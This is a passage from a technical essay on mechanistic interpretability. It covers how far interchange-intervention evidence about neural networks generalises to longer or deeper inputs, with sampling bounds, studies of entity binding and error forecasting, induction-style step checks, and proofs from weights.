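Inputs can also be new in different ways. Arrows and Turkish lira are new items in a familiar structure, whereas a seventh negation makes the structure deeper. A network might accept every currency and every nonsense noun in the same place and still have only six layers that can flip a truth value. Success with new items is therefore good evidence that a mechanism works for other items, but weak evidence that it works at greater depths.

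## Evidence that can reach beyond the tested lengths

A network can score perfectly on sentences with up to six negations and still fail at seven, and testing more pairs at the same depths won't rule that out. But experimenters have other kinds of evidence, some of which supports claims about inputs that nobody has run.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks with Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things go together. On the middle rung, they are about what happens when someone changes one of them, and on the top rung, about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Interchange scores belong on the middle rung. For example, suppose an experimenter changes a state inside a language model and the model then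 refuses more requests. This supports the claim that the change causes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that it will do so for a new kind of trick prompt. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers, and for roughly half of them the wording could suggest more than the method supported. (Common verbs such as "encodes" are ambiguous, so this isn't a count of false claims.)

Joshi and colleagues also regard claims on the top rung as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a network that always computes the same output from the same input, because the experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the altered state. But rerunning one prompt doesn't give a result for a longer one. For that, they recommend the theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. Roughly, one lists what may differ between the settings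 and checks whether the effect depends on it. A network uses the same weights for short and long sentences, but the states those weights process may differ.

The kinds of evidence below appear in order of how far they can reach:

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What one must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of swaps | A low failure rate for the sampled distribution | That later inputs come from a similar distribution |
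| Same hypothesis, longer inputs | The mechanism works up to the new limit | That nothing changes beyond it |
| Internal variables that forecast errors | A forecast for each new input | That the variables still go with correct answers there |
| Swaps that test a single step | A low error rate at depths nobody ran | That deeper inputs produce states like the tested ones |
| Proof from the weights | Every input that the proof covers | That the proof describes the real network's arithmetic |

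### What a clean sample rules out

If swaps fail at a rate *p* under the intervention distribution, the probability that *n* independent pairs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 pairs this gives the bound of 0.3 per cent mentioned earlier, and for 64 pairs it gives about 4.6 per cent.

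This bound can carry over to a different distribution, at a price. Let *P* be the distribution that the pairs came from and *Q* the one we care about, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the swap fails on pair *x* and 0 if it succeeds. If no pair is more than *w* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, then

$$\sum_x Q(x)f(x) \;=\; \sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)f(x) \;\le\; w\sum_x P(x)f(x)$$

The failure rate under *Q* is therefore at most *w* times the failure rate under *P*. Suppose that in the test each depth of negation was half as common as the one before, and that we want a claim about depths 1 to 12 with all depths equally common. Depth 12 has a probability of 1/4,096 in the test but 1/12 in the claim, so *w* is about 341. Multiplying 0.3 per cent by 341 gives more than 100 per cent, so the bound is uninformative. A test of 1,000 pairs would have only about a one in five chance of including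 any sentence of depth 12.

Drawing 1,000 pairs at each depth is much better. If none of the 12,000 swaps fails, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.55 per cent at all twelve depths. (The figure is higher than 0.3 per cent because twelve bounds must hold at once, so the 5 per cent chance of error is divided equally among them.) The test distribution assigns probability zero to depth 13, so *w* is infinite there, however many more pairs are drawn at the twelve tested depths.

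### From lists of three to lists of twenty

The next step is to fit an alignment on short inputs, freeze it, and test it on longer ones. If the interchange interventions still work, this rules out every rival hypothesis that predicts they would fail somewhere between the short lengths and the longer ones. If they stop working, either the model uses a different mechanism on longer inputs or the alignment depended on something peculiar to short inputs.

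Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) ran a closely related test in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They took a hypothesis that other researchers had confirmed on lists of two or three items and tested it on lists of up to 20. Because they copied the network's whole state at the last word of the prompt, they had no fitted alignment to carry over to the longer lists.

The task is to keep track of which things in a text belong together. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model should answer "Ann". On the usual view, the language model identifies the position of the group containing "pie", here the second, and then retrieves the person from that group. The corresponding high-level model has a single variable, the position of the group in question.

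Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two more mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find the group that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, the model has already located the answer in the text and carries a pointer to that word. It needs this pointer because it reads from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can't store "tea" at "Tim" to use later when answering who loves tea.

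To tell the mechanisms apart, they built pairs of base and source inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. For example, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

| What the copied state carries | Answer to the base question after the swap |
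|---|---|
| The position of the group (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The answer "pie" could also mean that the state already contained the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which doesn't occur in the base. If the state had contained the finished answer, the model would have output "cod". It did so only when they repeated the swap one layer later. At the earlier layer, the state therefore seems to hold a pointer, which can't retrieve a word that is missing from the base.

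In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, position almost completely determined the answers at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of them in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups close to the copied position, so the information about position was imprecise rather than absent. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for this imprecision. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the two models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested at every list length from 3 to 20, position lost influence over the middle groups as the list grew.

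They then fitted a high-level model that mixes all three mechanisms and compared its predictions with the network's output probabilities after a swap. On a scale where 1 means identical, the mixture scored 0.95 on average. The purely positional hypothesis scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 scored by treating all groups as equally likely.

Short lists could hide this because most of their positions are at the ends, where the positional mechanism works best. A list of two has no middle, and a list of three has only one middle item. The positional claim was roughly true of the lists those researchers tested, but it was a poor guide to longer ones.

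Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Li and colleagues returned to this task with ten groups, and Gemma 2 2B answered correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. When they applied their bucketing procedure to the positional hypothesis, only 24 per cent of input pairs were interchangeable. That figure may understate how often single swaps succeeded, because a pair counts only if the swap succeeds in both directions. The share of successful single swaps could be anywhere from 24 to 62 per cent. On the other hand, if the questions are spread evenly over the ten groups, a tenth of the pairs ask about the same position and are uninformative.

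The successes clustered in the first three groups and the last one. Li and colleagues used this pattern to predict which new prompts would be interchangeable. Among prompts about those four positions, 81 per cent of pairs were interchangeable and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90 per cent. A classifier that used features of the network's internal state did better, with 97 and 98 per cent, so position in the list doesn't fully explain where the hypothesis works.

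The fitted mixture has a separate lexical weight and a separate reflexive weight for each place in the list, so a longer list needs more weights. An alignment that isn't uniform has the same defect. This weakens the case for calling the mixture itself the common cause, even though all three mechanisms are at work throughout the list. A formula that gave the weights for any list length, fitted on lists of 10 and tested on lists of 20, would be much better evidence for a single mechanism.

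Gur-Arieh and colleagues also lengthened prompts without adding groups, by putting filler such as "this is a known fact" between them. The mixture hardly changed over a tenfold increase in tokens. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and at about 10,000 tokens the positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. So more items and more words have different effects, and an experimenter who always adds both together can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can show which of them a feature represents. A test of recursion that starts from "the key to the cabinets" therefore needs some phrases that are both deeper and longer, such as "the key to the cabinets in the rooms", and some that are only longer, such as "the key to the very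 old and rather dusty cabinets".

### Forecasting errors from inside the network

A variable found on familiar inputs can also help predict whether the network will get an unfamiliar one right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. Other researchers had already used two of these for swaps, the price ranges and the sentences about who receives a drink. The other three involved recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the inputs in two ways that leave the underlying problem the same, such as adding typos or translating the text. These changes often lowered accuracy, which fell from 96 to 80 per cent on the price task with typos and from 98 to 71 per cent on the drink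 sentences with new phrasing.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Collect inputs that the model answers correctly, and locate the high-level variable.
2. Run the model on the new input, and copy its value of the variable into several of the collected inputs.
3. Count how often the output is what the high-level model predicts for that value.

If most of these swaps succeed, the model has probably computed the variable in the usual way on the new input, and its answer is more likely to be right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

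Huang and colleagues measured each forecast by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes and beat earlier methods by 13.84 per cent on average. For prices in an unfamiliar currency format, it scored 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence. A classifier trained on the state at the last word of the prompt scored 0.627 on these prices, down from 0.955 on familiar prompts. That drop is good evidence that a state can correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs without being part of what makes them correct.

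Alignments with a higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, but once IIA was close to 1, further increases didn't help. Some variables in early layers had a very high IIA but gave poor forecasts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A perfect IIA for an early variable may therefore mean only that the model does the first part of the computation correctly. Huang and colleagues propose using forecasts to choose between alignments with similar IIAs.

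The results are less helpful for recursion than they look. Only one of the ten changes was specifically an increase in length, although another added distracting text, which also makes a prompt longer. With the increase in length, accuracy fell only from 97 to 96 per cent, and the model's confidence in its answer already gave a score of 0.931, so an internal variable could explain little more. Counterfactual simulation also has to be run on each new input, so it can be used to predict that the network will fail on a sentence with 30 negations, but it can't cover every depth in advance.

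### Testing one step instead of the whole sentence

Mathematicians prove claims about all whole numbers by induction. They show that the claim holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. A person adds long numbers by composing dispositions column by column, which suggests that induction could also be used for a network.

Consider a recurrent network that reads "not" and "indeed" after a simple sentence such as *Fa*. Let *h* be its entire state, and let *g*(*h*, word) be the state after it reads one more word. The experimenter has to find a set of states *R*₁ that count as true and a set *R*₀ that count as false, such that three conditions hold:

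- **Start.** Every simple sentence puts the network in *R*₁ if it is true and in *R*₀ if it is false.
- **Step.** From *every* state in *R*₁, "not" leads into *R*₀ and "indeed" leads back into *R*₁, and likewise with *R*₀ and *R*₁ exchanged.
- **Answer.** The network outputs "true" from every state in *R*₁ and "false" from every state in *R*₀.

The start condition covers depth 0, and the step condition extends the result from each depth to the next. Together with the answer condition, they guarantee the right output at every depth.

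The step condition must hold in every state, which is a strong requirement. If the network also counts words and stops flipping after 50, the count is part of *h*, and the condition fails in states with a count of 50, which short sentences never produce. So besides testing single steps, the experimenter has to show that deeper sentences never take the network outside the region where the step works.

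A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can be done. Its state is one number, and it reads the words like this:

$$\text{not: } h \mapsto \tanh(-2h) \qquad\qquad \text{indeed: } h \mapsto \tanh(2h)$$

The function tanh is always increasing, and its values lie between −1 and 1. Let *R*₁ be the interval from 0.9 to 1 and *R*₀ the interval from −1 to −0.9. Since tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.947 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, "not" takes every state in *R*₁ to a state between −0.964 and −0.947, which is inside *R*₀. The other cases follow by symmetry. If simple sentences start in the right interval, and the network answers "true" for positive states and "false" for negative ones, these two values of tanh are enough to show that the network is right about sentences of any length.

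The network that multiplies its state by −0.99 at each "not" fails this check when it has unlimited precision. For any positive lower end of *R*₁, one negation takes a state at that end closer to zero than *R*₀ allows. The tanh network passes because tanh pulls its state back towards a fixed size. Its state would stay inside the intervals even if something disturbed it by up to 0.03 after every word.

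Trained networks are rarely so well behaved, and an error that turns true into false is not one that tanh can repair. Suppose each step goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently. If an error spoils everything after it, the network is right after *k* steps with probability 0.99ᵏ. If each error merely reverses the truth value, a second error cancels the first, and the answer is right whenever the number of errors is even, which has probability

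$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\times 0.01)^k}{2} = \frac{1+0.98^k}{2}$$

| Steps | Errors persist | A second error cancels the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

After 200 steps, the network whose errors cancel performs close to chance. An IIA of 0.99 for a single step supports a reliable answer only for a few steps, so it is not near-perfect evidence for an unbounded rule.

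Combined with the sampling bound, this shows how many swaps one needs. After 1,000 single-step swaps without a failure, the error rate per step is probably below 0.3 per cent. The probability of any error in 50 steps is then at most 50 × 0.3 = 15 per cent, even if the errors aren't independent. To bring that bound down to 1 per cent, one must show that the error rate per step is below 0.02 per cent, which takes about 15,000 swaps without a failure. This assumes that the states at each depth are no harder for the network than the ones in the sample.

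Researchers have trouble getting good swaps in language models for even one step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to swap the carry in four-digit addition between pairs of problems. Each swap should change exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap that has no effect always fails. The alignment came from a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how much of the state to swap. It was trained on 1,024 pairs and given a final test on 64 new ones. In two versions of the model with different post-training, the swap gave the expected answer on one and eight of the 64 new pairs (1.6 and 12.5 per cent), even though the swapped region took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. The models may still use a carry, since the search covered only four layers and two places in the text, but these results cannot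 support an induction.

Transformers raise a more basic difficulty. A recurrent network's next state depends only on its current state and the next word, so the step condition is about one object of fixed size. At each word, a transformer can use everything it has stored for the earlier words, and this store grows with the sentence. The sets *R*₀ and *R*₁ would have to contain stores of every size, and the experimenter would have to show that attention still picks out the right item when the store contains a thousand items.

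### Whether training produces a reusable step

Evans thought that the way people learn sentences would show which inner states they have. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to networks. Examples of one length should help a network with other lengths if it learns one step and reuses it, but not if it learns a separate solution for each length.

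Their main task is to add up a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after division by *m*. For *m* = 2 this is PARITY, the problem of evaluating a string of "not" and "indeed". They searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn the task, trying 15 combinations of settings for each size. Let $N_n$ be the number of examples needed for sequences of length *n* alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed for all lengths from 2 to *L* mixed together. Their sharing factor is

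$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

A κ well above 1 means that learning some lengths helps with learning others. A κ of about 1 suggests separate solutions for different lengths, and a κ below 1 means that learning all lengths together takes more examples than learning each one separately.

The results for PARITY, when the networks saw only the final answers, show the effect clearly:

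| Network | Length 10 only | Lengths 2–10 | Length 30 only | Lengths 2–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, six layers | 364 examples | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network), one layer | 101 examples | 21 | 309 | 54 |

Adding short sequences made the task easier for the recurrent networks and harder for the transformer. For remainders after division by 5, with lengths up to 10, the transformer's κ was around 1 or lower in every training format. The recurrent networks' κ was far above 1 when they saw only the final answer or when they had to give the running total after each number.

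The transformer's lowest value, 0.28, came from the format in which it read the whole sequence and then wrote out all the running totals. In that format, the mixed lengths took more than three times as many examples to learn as the single lengths did in total. Writing out the steps lets a transformer, in principle, reuse one mechanism for each of them, but evidently a network may not learn to do so.

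As evidence about finished networks, κ has the same weakness as Evans's evidence from learning. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't intervene on the networks' states, and short sequences might speed up learning for a reason other than a shared step. But the finished networks with a high κ also handled sequences longer than any in training, while those with a κ of 1 or less didn't. Together these results make a good case that the recurrent networks learned a reusable step. The case against large language models is weaker, because the transformers here were tiny and trained only on this task.

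Training on longer inputs doesn't remove the problem. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which models predicted the sum or the length of a sequence. Raising the maximum training length reduced the error on longer sequences, but the error still rose with length.

Results on nested sentences depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that transformers nearly always chose the right verb in a short inner clause, but did worse than chance when a few extra words separated the inner subject from its verb. Human participants also found these verbs difficult, but made fewer errors. Andrew Lampinen objected that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the larger models did better than the people had, even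 on deeper nesting than the people had faced. Poor performance therefore may not mean that a model lacks the rule. However, both studies measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the models handle shallow and deep nesting with the same mechanism.

### Proofs from the weights

An experimenter who can read a network's weights can use them to prove a bound on its accuracy instead of sampling inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that return the largest of *K* numbers. They covered four values of *K* and networks from 151 training runs with different random starting points. Such a bound covers every input of the given size and, unlike a bound from sampling, has no 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

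The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. With 50 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes 50⁴ = 6.25 million runs. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can check far fewer cases. For example, if the network gives a larger number more attention than a smaller one regardless of what else is in the list, one could first check the 50² = 2,500 pairs of numbers and then show that the result holds for whole lists. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful accounts of the mechanism also led to tighter bounds.

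Even proven accuracy doesn't establish a common cause, since a network with a memorised list can be accurate too. A brute-force proof has one line for each case, like Evans's list theory. But a short proof covers all the cases with a few facts about a few parts of the network, and it can succeed only if those parts are responsible for the network's accuracy in every case. So a short proof is good evidence of a common cause, and the number of cases it covers per line is a rough measure of how much the cause explains.

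The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that trained networks only approximate the tidy mechanism. The weights deviate from it in many small ways, with no apparent pattern. In a real run most of these deviations probably cancel out, but a proof that doesn't examine them one by one must allow for the case in which they all add up, and together these allowances weaken the bound.

Their proofs also hold for one list length at a time. The proof for the tanh network covers every length because it identifies a region of states that no word can take the network out of. Finding and checking such a region in a trained recurrent network with hundreds of dimensions would require software. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers some of the tools. Its algorithms find circuits that match the network for every input in a continuous region, and circuits that keep matching it while the values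 patched into the rest of the network vary over a continuous range. The step condition also requires a guarantee over whole ranges of states instead of sampled ones, but for a step that the network repeats rather than a single pass through a circuit.

A proof must also account for the computer's rounding of every number. Rounding does not change the conclusion for the tanh network, because the errors are far smaller than the 0.03 margin in its intervals. But for the network that multiplies by −0.99, a proof that ignored rounding would reach the wrong conclusion about how the network behaves when run on a computer.
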